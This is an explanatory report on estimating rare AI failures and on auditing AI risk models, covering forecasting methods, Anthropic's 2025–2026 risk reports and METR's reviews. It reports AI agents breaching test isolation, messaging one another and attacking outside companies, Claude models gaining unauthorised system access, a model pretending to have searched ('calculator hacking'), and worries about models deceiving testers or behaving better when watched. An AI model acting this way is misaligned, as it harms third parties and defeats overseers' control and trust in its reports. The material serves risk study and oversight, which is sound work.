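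Littlewood and Strigini show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who starts with almost no opinion about a program's failure rate, and then sees it run for t hours without a failure, should put the chance of another s failure-free hours at t ÷ (t + s). By this formula, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, but only about a 1% chance of surviving the next 100,000. Claims that go far beyond the testing period need strong evidence besides the test record.

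AI developers can run thousands of tests in parallel, which helps them find rare failures. But they replace their systems every few months, and each new system starts with no record of its own. Its predecessor's record is evidence about the new system only if the two behave alike.

The rule of three also assumes that testers recognise a failure when it happens. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an opinion piece by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not notice a flat spare until he needs it. The engineer fears that training a model to pass tests for deception will also teach it to deceive without getting caught, which would turn evident failures into hidden ones. If testers notice only one failure in ten, 3,000 apparently clean runs give an upper bound on the failure rate of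 1% instead of 0.1%.

### Ten failures in 122 runs

Testers sometimes see a new failure mode, but only a few times. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that works well with small counts, is about 4.5% to 14.4%, which rules out zero as an input to the risk estimate.

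The interval assumes the runs were independent. They would not be if testers ran each of about a dozen tasks ten times and the agent tended to do the same thing each time. With a correlation of 0.3 between repeats of the same task, the 122 runs would contain about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 3% to 22%.

Even a precise rate from an evaluation would not apply to ordinary deployment. Testers choose the tasks, tools and permissions, and they have good reason to choose situations where an agent might overstep. Most everyday jobs are less likely to lead an agent to do so. If one everyday job in 1,000 resembled the test, and agents never overstepped in the others, the 8.2% rate would imply about 82 unsanctioned actions per million jobs. Applying the rate to every job would predict 82,000.

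The 8.2% could also understate the risk, because an agent may behave better when it recognises a test, and an employer may give it wider access than the testers did. Correcting the rate would require knowing how often ordinary users create such situations, and running more tests won't measure that exposure. The 8.2% is more useful for comparing the system with another tested under the same conditions.

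### How likely is the next incident to be of a new type?

The rule of three applies to a failure mode that somebody has already named. The Good–Turing estimate, which comes from the codebreaking work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, addresses the ones nobody has seen:

chance that the next incident is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ total incidents

If a database holds 200 incidents, and 30 of them are of types that appear only once, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. This is because an incident removed at random and treated as the next to arrive would look new only if it were the sole example of its type, which is true of 30 of the 200.

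Unusually, the database contains evidence about what is missing from it. A risk model that covers every recorded type could still have no category for about 15% of the next incidents. The estimate gives the probability of a new type but not its severity, so these incidents could account for almost none of the harm or most of it.

The formula also assumes that the next incident comes from the same source as the previous 200. That assumption fails when the systems change. A database made up mostly of chatbot incidents contains little evidence about agents that can spend money and run programs. The share of incidents that are of a new type could jump from 15% to 50% in the year that companies adopt these agents.

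Changes in reporting can distort the estimate even when the incidents themselves don't change. If duplicate press reports put each of the 30 one-off events in the database twice, no type appears exactly once and the estimate falls to zero. A kind of harm that victims have kept quiet about can look new when one of them first reports it. The estimate also depends on how finely an editor divides incidents into types. An editor who files every fraud under "fraud" will find fewer one-off types than one who separates voice, video and email fraud.

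### Forecasting from near-failures

When a test finds no failures, one way to estimate the risk is to extrapolate from near-failures. A model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000 looks the same in a short test as one that always refuses, but it is closer to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of extrapolation to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test.

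One forecasting method assigns each prompt an elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. It converts p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test set. These scores often fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst prompt in a larger set.

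Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The base-10 logarithms of those probabilities are −4 and −3, so making the prompt ten times rarer multiplied the logarithm by 0.75. If that pattern continues:

| One prompt in | Logarithm of p | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −3 | 0.1% |
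| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.69 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.27 | 5% |

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on Claude models, using machine-written prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all set-ups, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the worst case 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

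They simulated deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, but real ones can be millions of times larger. They drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source and left the effect of changes in users' behaviour for later work. Most of their tests measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, because calculating the chance of any harmful reply took too much computation.

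In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate of rare harmful replies with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample its replies, and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If half the altered model's replies are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of those, the original's rate of harmful replies is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. On their benchmarks, this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model.

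They also showed that a single reply can be misleading. The most likely reply from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful questions, but after 10,000 attempts at each question, the model had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated failure probability of about five in a trillion on one question, but one of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 0.15%. A tester who uses a single wording could therefore underestimate how often a request will succeed when users phrase it differently.

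Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded questions to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the questions at random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same question, which made the forecast easier. They also used small models, single exchanges and an automated judge of harm. The method requires access to a model's internal workings.

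In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) got less favourable results when they tested the straight-line forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

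A rare type of prompt can cause this error. In another of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks, and the rest were milder. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of the optimised attacks, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the milder prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a better forecasting formula wouldn't help if the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

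This probably also explains why Jones and colleagues underestimated less often. They generated all the prompts about a given substance from one set of instructions, so the worst ones were likely to be more extreme versions of the others. Real users write more varied prompts. The forecast can allow for a known type of failure becoming more frequent at scale, but not for a type of input that is missing from the test.

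Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In their two main experiments, this training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. They worked with models of at most 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

### Rehearsing a release with old conversations

A developer with many users can test a new system on the kinds of requests it will receive. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often each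 will occur after release. The same grader then checks real conversations after release to measure how accurate the forecast was.

The simulation also makes the test harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to identify tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

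Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They suspect the biggest difference was that the software they used to generate the replies didn't match the live product's, which they have since fixed. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly.

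On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. An analyst who carries over old rates will often be right, but will miss the large changes, which matter most.

Calculator hacking was new when it appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one fairly common behaviour, and they checked afterwards. Simulations can miss much rarer failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1 million simulated ones, but would occur about 100 times in a billion real ones.

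More simulated conversations would help with rarely observed failures, but not with failures that depend on new abilities. If a system can send email for the first time, old conversations contain no examples of people using it to send email. Williams and colleagues say that even oversampling risky conversations would not be enough in such cases.

### When runs influence one another

All the calculations above become unreliable if one run can affect another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

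The barriers between the agents failed, and so did the barrier between the test and the outside world. A risk model that treated each run as a separate event would have been wrong about the size of the incident even if its probability was right. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping. The chance that at least one does is about 11%. If the agents are isolated from each other, the expected number of escapes is 0.12. If the first to escape brings 700 others along, the probability of an incident is still 11%, but the expected number of escapes is about 79.

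Communication also changes what evaluators can infer from the runs. One agent's idea may have influenced hundreds of others, so the 1,200 runs are closer to a single trial with many participants. The observed rate of 58% (700 of 1,200) is therefore not the probability that an agent will attack a company. For the same reason, if the agents had exchanged messages and attacked nobody, an evaluator could not have used the rule of three to claim a rate below 0.25%.

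The attack happened during testing, so a risk model that counts exposure only from the day of release would have left it out.

### Fukushima

The Fukushima accident of 2011 involved both a missing scenario and a false assumption of independence. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had estimated that damage to a reactor's core would occur about once per million reactor-years at full power. Experience alone could not support that estimate. By the rule of three, 40 years without an accident at one reactor gives an upper bound of about 7.5% a year, so the confidence in a much lower figure came from the risk model.

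According to the National Research Council, the model covered only events that began inside the plant, so it left out earthquakes and tsunamis. Guidelines for assessing earthquake risk had existed since 2006, but there were none for tsunamis. TEPCO's analysts considered a complete loss of power, but because they studied each reactor separately, they assumed that a neighbouring reactor could supply electricity.

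The tsunami was higher than the plant's designers had allowed for, and it flooded the backup power equipment of several reactors at once. Units 1, 2 and 3 could not get power from their neighbours, and all three cores melted. Unit 5 could, because Unit 6 still had a working diesel generator. If the three failures had been independent, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, the chance of all three in the same year would have been one in a billion billion.

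The same error is possible with AI safeguards. Suppose a filter, a monitor and a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if there is also a one-in-1,000 chance of something that defeats all three, such as a stolen administrator password, the chance that all three fail is about one in 1,000. Making any one safeguard ten times more reliable would hardly change that. The developer may also have no record of such an event from which to estimate its probability.

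## What happened when inputs to Anthropic's risk reports proved wrong?

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published a series of reports assessing its own catastrophic risks. It later discovered and disclosed that some of the facts behind them were wrong. METR, an outside organization, reviewed several of the reports. Nearly all of the reports' verdicts are in words rather than numbers, so the series also shows what happens to a rating such as "very low" when an input proves wrong.

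### The pilot report of October 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, considered whether a Claude model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by doing deliberately poor safety research or hiding a back door in code. They examined nine ways this could happen with Claude Opus 4, mostly using evidence up to August 20, 2025, and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. They argued that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its actions during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

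METR agreed with the rating. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists nine minor and three significant issues, down from 17 and six in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might act on a bad goal "instinctively", without first writing out reasoning that a monitor could catch, though METR thought this unlikely in so limited a model. METR also asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence proved wrong.

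METR's summary calls the risk "low", while a later passage about the same model calls it "very low". This difference hardly mattered in 2025 but was the main news by August 2026.

### The February 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered the whole company and centred on Claude Opus 4.6. It rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that individuals or small groups would use Anthropic's models to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research and development (R&D) "very low", and the risk from novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Just below the table of ratings, it described all four risks as "low".

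Anthropic did put a number on the size of the harm, giving priority to kinds of sabotage that could make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. But "very low" could still describe either the chance of sabotage or the chance of catastrophe that sabotage adds. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 1%, and there is also a 1% chance of sabotage that raises it by half, sabotage adds 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 20,000, to the chance of catastrophe. That is 200 times smaller than the 1% chance of sabotage, so two readers who both accept the rating could differ 200-fold on the risk it describes.

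METR was less satisfied this time, and wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, that it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. METR still accepted the "very low" rating because of evidence that emerged later. An estimate can thus be right even when the argument for it is too weak. Someone who checks only whether disaster followed would judge the estimate sound, but would not learn how far to trust the next one made in the same way.

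In April, between the report and METR's review, the company had assessed its new Mythos Preview model in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). It used almost the same words as before, with an addition:

| Date | Main models assessed | Rating of sabotage or misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
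| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

Anthropic therefore believed that the risk had already risen by April. The phrase "very low" covered the risk both before and after that increase, so anyone who tracked only that phrase would have dated the change to August.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

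Anthropic's August 14 report covered the period to July 15 and raised the company's rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Anthropic attributed the rise to greater uncertainty in general, and said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

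The two explanations are compatible, since an unexpected incident is a good reason to be less sure. Greater uncertainty alone can justify a higher rating, because it raises the mean even when the best guess stays the same. If the best guess for a disaster is one in 10,000 and the uncertainty grows from a factor of 10 to a factor of 30, the mean of a lognormal distribution rises from about two in 10,000 to about 4.5 in 10,000.

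The incidents are clear evidence that a barrier failed, but much weaker and more ambiguous evidence that the models had misaligned goals. In July, Anthropic described three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

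The count of three was also wrong. On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the February report. So when Anthropic rated the model's sabotage risk "very low but not negligible", a relevant incident had already happened without the company's knowledge.

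### The claims behind the rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August rests the misalignment rating on eight claims. In simplified form, they are:

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. The models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
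| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| 5. Safeguards mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6. Safeguards mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7. The threat modelling | Sufficient |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | Low |

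None of these claims includes a percentage, and their terms belong to different scales. "Unlikely" describes a probability, "low" in the second and fourth claims describes probability and harm combined, and "sufficient" means that a standard has been met. Completeness uncertainty arises in the seventh claim, and "sufficient" does not indicate how much harm the omitted threats might add.

The third claim shows that a conclusion can depend heavily on how such words are combined. Anthropic bases its rating of "very unlikely" on four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment, a set of tests for bad behaviour and goals, each suggest that hidden pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Two arguments about training each suggest that it is only "somewhat unlikely".

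Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and each figure is what someone who began at even odds would believe after seeing that line of evidence alone. If the four lines are independent, the odds multiply:

0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018

That is a probability of slightly under 2%, which most people would call very unlikely. But if all four lines rest on the same underlying facts, together they support a probability no lower than 20%, the figure for the strongest line alone. The real overlap is probably somewhere in between. A model that can hide its capabilities might pass the alignment assessment and also have made earlier models look safer than they were, so an error in the first claim would weaken two of the four lines.

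Anthropic acknowledges much of this. It expresses doubts about evaluation awareness and lists as a limitation that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. Either problem would affect several claims at once.

The argument has also changed since the pilot. In 2025, the first general claim was that Opus 4 was too unreliable for complex tasks. That claim is not among the eight made in August, the first of which concerns only covert capabilities. As the models improved, the argument came to depend more on tests of their goals and on monitoring, both of which are harder to verify than a poor score on a long programming task.

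### The inactive filters

The other discovery concerned biological weapons and was unrelated to the misalignment rating, although some press accounts conflated the two. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, that are meant to block help with building such weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters did not run on some of Anthropic's contractor traffic from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with them, until April 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), puts the unfiltered traffic at 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 vetted contractors, who were providing human feedback on the models.

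The gap could not affect the pilot report, which had not covered weapons, but the February report did cover them. In it, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers first among the protections for its more capable models, and mentioned bug bounties and other adversarial tests as evidence that they worked. Those tests measured how well a filter performs when it is on. Assessing the risk also required knowing the share of traffic on which the filters were running. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a place where risk could arise, and the February assessment did not account for traffic that had no filters running.

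A hypothetical calculation shows that such an input can matter more when the safeguard is more effective. Suppose 1% of dangerous requests come through a channel with no filter. If the filter stops 95% of the dangerous requests it screens, this gap raises the share that gets through from 5% to about 6%. If the filter stops 99.9%, the same gap raises the share from 0.1% to 1.1%, an elevenfold increase.

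The contractors had been vetted, so dangerous requests were probably rarer among them than among the public. The number of conversations is therefore a poor measure of the added risk. Even 133 million conversations would add little risk if almost none of the people involved wanted to hurt anyone, and a single capable attacker could account for most of the added risk.

A post on the blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the rating for known kinds of weapons also worsened after the company disclosed the gap, though not beyond "low". It says automated R&D stayed at "low", but the February table had rated it "very low". Even attentive readers evidently find it hard to keep track of these phrases.

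### What the search of transcripts could establish

After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to review the conversations from the affected period. According to iXBT, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as suspicious, about one in 111,000. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 440 from elsewhere. Staff or reviewers read 62 closely, and the company found no clear malicious use.

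The search result makes widespread abuse unlikely. If many contractors had been openly asking for help with weapons, the search would very probably have found some of them.

A single serious case is harder to rule out. If the scan recognises 80% of dangerous conversations and there was only one, it had a one-in-five chance of missing it. Nobody can work out the scan's real recognition rate from the number of transcripts it flagged, because it would flag few transcripts whether dangerous conversations were rare or it missed most of them.

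The close reading also has limits. If the 62 transcripts had been a random sample of the flagged ones, finding nothing malicious would be consistent with up to about 5% of all flagged transcripts, or nearly 60, being malicious. The 62 were more likely the ones that looked worst, which would make the result more reassuring, but there is no way to quantify how much. Reviewers also have to guess intentions from what somebody typed. A legitimate researcher and a would-be attacker can ask the same question about a virus without mentioning what they will do with the answer.

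Another of Anthropic's searches initially missed an incident. The company first looked for cybersecurity incidents in roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three. That search missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

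Finding all four incidents again gives some idea of the scan's sensitivity, but the test is limited. A scan that detected only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20, so the result rules out only detection rates below 47%. The test was also easier because the people who built the wider search knew what the four cases looked like.

### Why one fault made others more likely

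Anthropic said that discovering the inactive filters made it think other undiscovered problems were more likely. This follows because the fault lasted eleven months, and a fault that goes uncaught for that long suggests that staff checks don't work.

Suppose the company had thought there was an 80% chance that its checks were good, meaning that a fault of this kind had only a 5% chance of lasting eleven months. If the checks were poor, the chance was 60%. Before the discovery, the overall chance that such a fault would last that long was:

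0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%

After one has lasted that long, the probability that the checks are good falls from 80% to 25%. The chance that another fault of the same kind would last eleven months is then:

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 60% ≈ 46%

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the filter gap caused harm, so neither the clean result of the transcript search nor switching the filters back on invalidates it. The fault should also lower confidence in safeguards unrelated to biology if the same people or procedures check them. Raising every rating by a fixed factor would go too far, because some safeguards may have much better checks than others.

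### Thresholds that moved

Between February and August, Anthropic changed two of the thresholds it uses to decide whether a danger has arrived. One concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. iXBT reports that the old threshold covered models that significantly help attackers, while the new one covers only models that functionally replace scarce human expertise. A model that saves an expert team months of work without replacing any of its members could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, so a finding of "not crossed" in August rules out less than it would have in February.

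The other threshold concerns the automation of AI research. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic now looks for a doubling of the pace of progress from its rate before AI began to speed it up. In February, the company stressed that Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate R&D. Faster progress and full automation are different measures, because the pace could double while people still make every important decision. A system could also automate a whole field without speeding it up if experiments still took as long to finish.

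The new version has the advantage of using a doubling, which is a number someone can try to check. But readers can't compare the two reports directly without applying one threshold to both sets of models. Anthropic also changed the scope, replacing February's "sabotage" category with "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

Anthropic judged in August that progress had not doubled, but said it was less confident in this than before. One reason, according to ai.rud.is, is that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations had saturated. The models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer tell them apart.

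### METR's autumn reviews

METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

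The scope limits how much that agreement shows. People working only from a report can judge whether its conclusions follow from its inputs and may notice that an input looks implausible, but they can't discover that a filter was off if the report doesn't mention it.

On November 5, METR published the results of a much deeper investigation, for which Anthropic had shared extensive internal data, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, although Anthropic had judged that they had not.

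These two findings are consistent, since an early-warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before the danger becomes severe. But the disagreement still matters, because anyone who took "not crossed" as a fact would think there was more time left than METR does.

The main numbers come from a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI.

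Anthropic's threshold of 2 falls inside that interval. If the uncertainty above the central estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is higher than 2. The choice of baseline could also move the central estimate above the threshold. Anthropic measures against the pace before any acceleration by AI, while METR measures against the pace before October 2025. If AI had already sped up the work by 10% by then, the estimate on Anthropic's baseline would be 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1.

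The figure has two other limitations as evidence about the August report. It includes models that Anthropic finished after July 15, so the pace in July may have been lower. It also measures points on a benchmark index, and equal gains in points may not reflect equal amounts of real progress.

Different indicators would give very different answers. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. An analyst who took those estimates as the pace of progress would have concluded long ago that the threshold had been crossed. The gap between 12 and 1.9 probably exists both because people overestimate the help they get and because finishing some tasks 12 times as fast doesn't make a company advance 12 times as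 fast.

Leaving out unreleased models would instead lower the estimate. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that including the latest internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from her colleagues' work and Anthropic's policy that the threshold had already been crossed. METR's review called this "plausible", and Cotra presented her stronger claim as her own reading.

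Outsiders have little chance of settling the question, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have produced agreement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stands relative to its policy.

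### Did the review work, or had the earlier ratings claimed too much?

There is a good case that the process worked. Anthropic found the filter gap, disclosed it and explained what it implied about unknown problems. It also raised the misalignment rating when it could have defended the old one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately encouraged because the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose, provided it had not silently left out the worst. A developer that never revises a rating may not be looking for errors, and if critics treat every correction as a scandal, companies will publish fewer corrections.

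Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review the report and published the review. iXBT reports that the model found the report mostly candid, but found one section more reassuring than the full record allowed and objected that the report left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair. Publishing the review was a good decision, although a model can hardly be an independent reviewer of a report about its own dangers.

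Whether Anthropic claimed too much in its earlier ratings depends on when the facts behind each revision became true. New and more capable models arrived after February, so Anthropic can't be faulted for leaving them out. But the filters had already been off for nine months when the February report appeared, so its "very low" rating for known kinds of weapons relied on a protection that was missing from part of the company's traffic. In giving that rating, Anthropic claimed more than it knew, and this would be true even if the later search had proved that nobody exploited the gap.

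The evidence on the other two ratings is less one-sided. METR accepted the "very low" rating for automated R&D but found the argument for it inadequate. On misalignment, Anthropic already had the January incident in its records in February, but it did not think that even the evidence it had by August ruled out "very low". The earlier rating may have fairly reflected what Anthropic knew but allowed too little for what it had not noticed.

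Review contributed indirectly to one of the discoveries. Anthropic's own search had missed the fourth incident, but the company found the transcripts containing it while assembling the raw records METR had requested.

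## What should an audit of a risk model check?

METR's request exposed the gap in Anthropic's search only by chance. In an audit, someone who did not produce a risk estimate deliberately looks for such gaps by examining the estimate, its inputs and its use. The auditor identifies the decision the estimate is meant to inform, traces the inputs, tests the safeguards and repeats the calculation. The auditor also challenges the model's structure and list of scenarios, compares forecasts with events, and reports what would change the conclusion.

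### The decision behind the number

Suppose the developer in the invented case will release its AI system without identity checks if the uplift is below $10 million a year, and the estimate is $5 million. Correcting an error would not change that decision if it raised the estimate by a fifth, but would if it doubled the estimate. The auditor needs to know the $10 million limit to tell which errors are worth investigating.

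The use also determines what kind of estimate is good enough. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a risk threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while choosing between safeguards may need only a lower bound or the direction of the effect. A model can therefore pass an audit for one use and fail it for another. It helps to get the intended use in writing before looking at any inputs, because a developer whose number is wrong may be tempted to say it was only an illustration.

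### A register of assumptions

Wisakanto and colleagues complain that AI developers often leave the critical assumptions behind their safety evaluations undocumented, so that nobody can verify what the resulting claims cover. A register of assumptions fixes this, provided that each entry also states when it expires. Here is an entry for the third step of the invented case:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
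| Input | Probability that an intruder with administrator rights copies and locks the data before anyone notices, with help from the AI system |
| Value | 0.05 (range 0.01 to 0.10) |
| Evidence | Median of three experts' estimates (0.03, 0.05 and 0.10), made after they saw the system's score on a hacking benchmark |
| Assumes | Benchmark tasks are sound; the system did not hide its abilities; an intruder gets one try; victims have someone watching the network |
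| Confidence | Low; quality score 0.25 out of 1 |
| Effect on result | Each extra 0.01 adds $2 million a year to both expected harm and uplift |
| Expires if | The developer changes the system or its safeguards; someone finds a fault in the benchmark; investigators document real attacks at this step; six months pass |
| Last check | September 1, 2026, by the risk team, against the experts' written answers |

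Expiry conditions are the part people are most likely to leave out. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes how banks priced bundles of mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. The formula needed an estimate of the correlation between mortgage defaults, which the banks took from a short period of rising house prices. If the entry for that estimate had included "recheck if house prices stop rising", someone would have had a reason to withdraw it before the losses occurred.

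The auditor traces each entry to the original evidence. For the third step, the auditor reads the experts' answers and the benchmark's raw results, and confirms that the tested version of the system is the one the developer plans to release. A citation to the developer's earlier report doesn't count as original evidence, because that report may have cited a guess.

Some assumptions go unrecorded because nobody noticed making them. Saltelli and colleagues describe a Dutch attempt to find such assumptions after the fact. A government institute had calculated that overhead power lines caused 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, in a country with about 110 cases. Reviewers found 35 assumptions in the calculation, several of which the institute had never stated. They then ranked the assumptions by influence in a workshop that included the institute's experts. The most influential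 was that power lines cause leukaemia at all, which the ministry had asked the institute to assume. The assumptions with the greatest expected influence also had the weakest support. The most troublesome ones were in figures the institute had taken from other researchers, so an auditor who checked only the institute's own work would have missed them.

### Scoring the quality of a number

A range shows how uncertain an analyst thinks a number is, but not whether the number came from 10,000 measurements or a conversation over lunch. NUSAP, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz proposed in 1990, adds that information. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment (an expert's judgement of reliability) and pedigree (an account of how someone produced the number). Van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*,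 score pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria. An auditor might score the third step like this:

| Criterion | A score of 4 means | A score of 0 means | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Exact measure of the quantity | No clear relation to it | 1: a benchmark is a weak stand-in for a defended company |
| Empirical basis | Large sample, measured directly | Crude speculation | 1: educated guesses |
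| Method | Best available practice | No visible rigour | 2: acceptable, but experts disagree about its reliability |
| Validation | Checked against independent measurements | No check | 0 |

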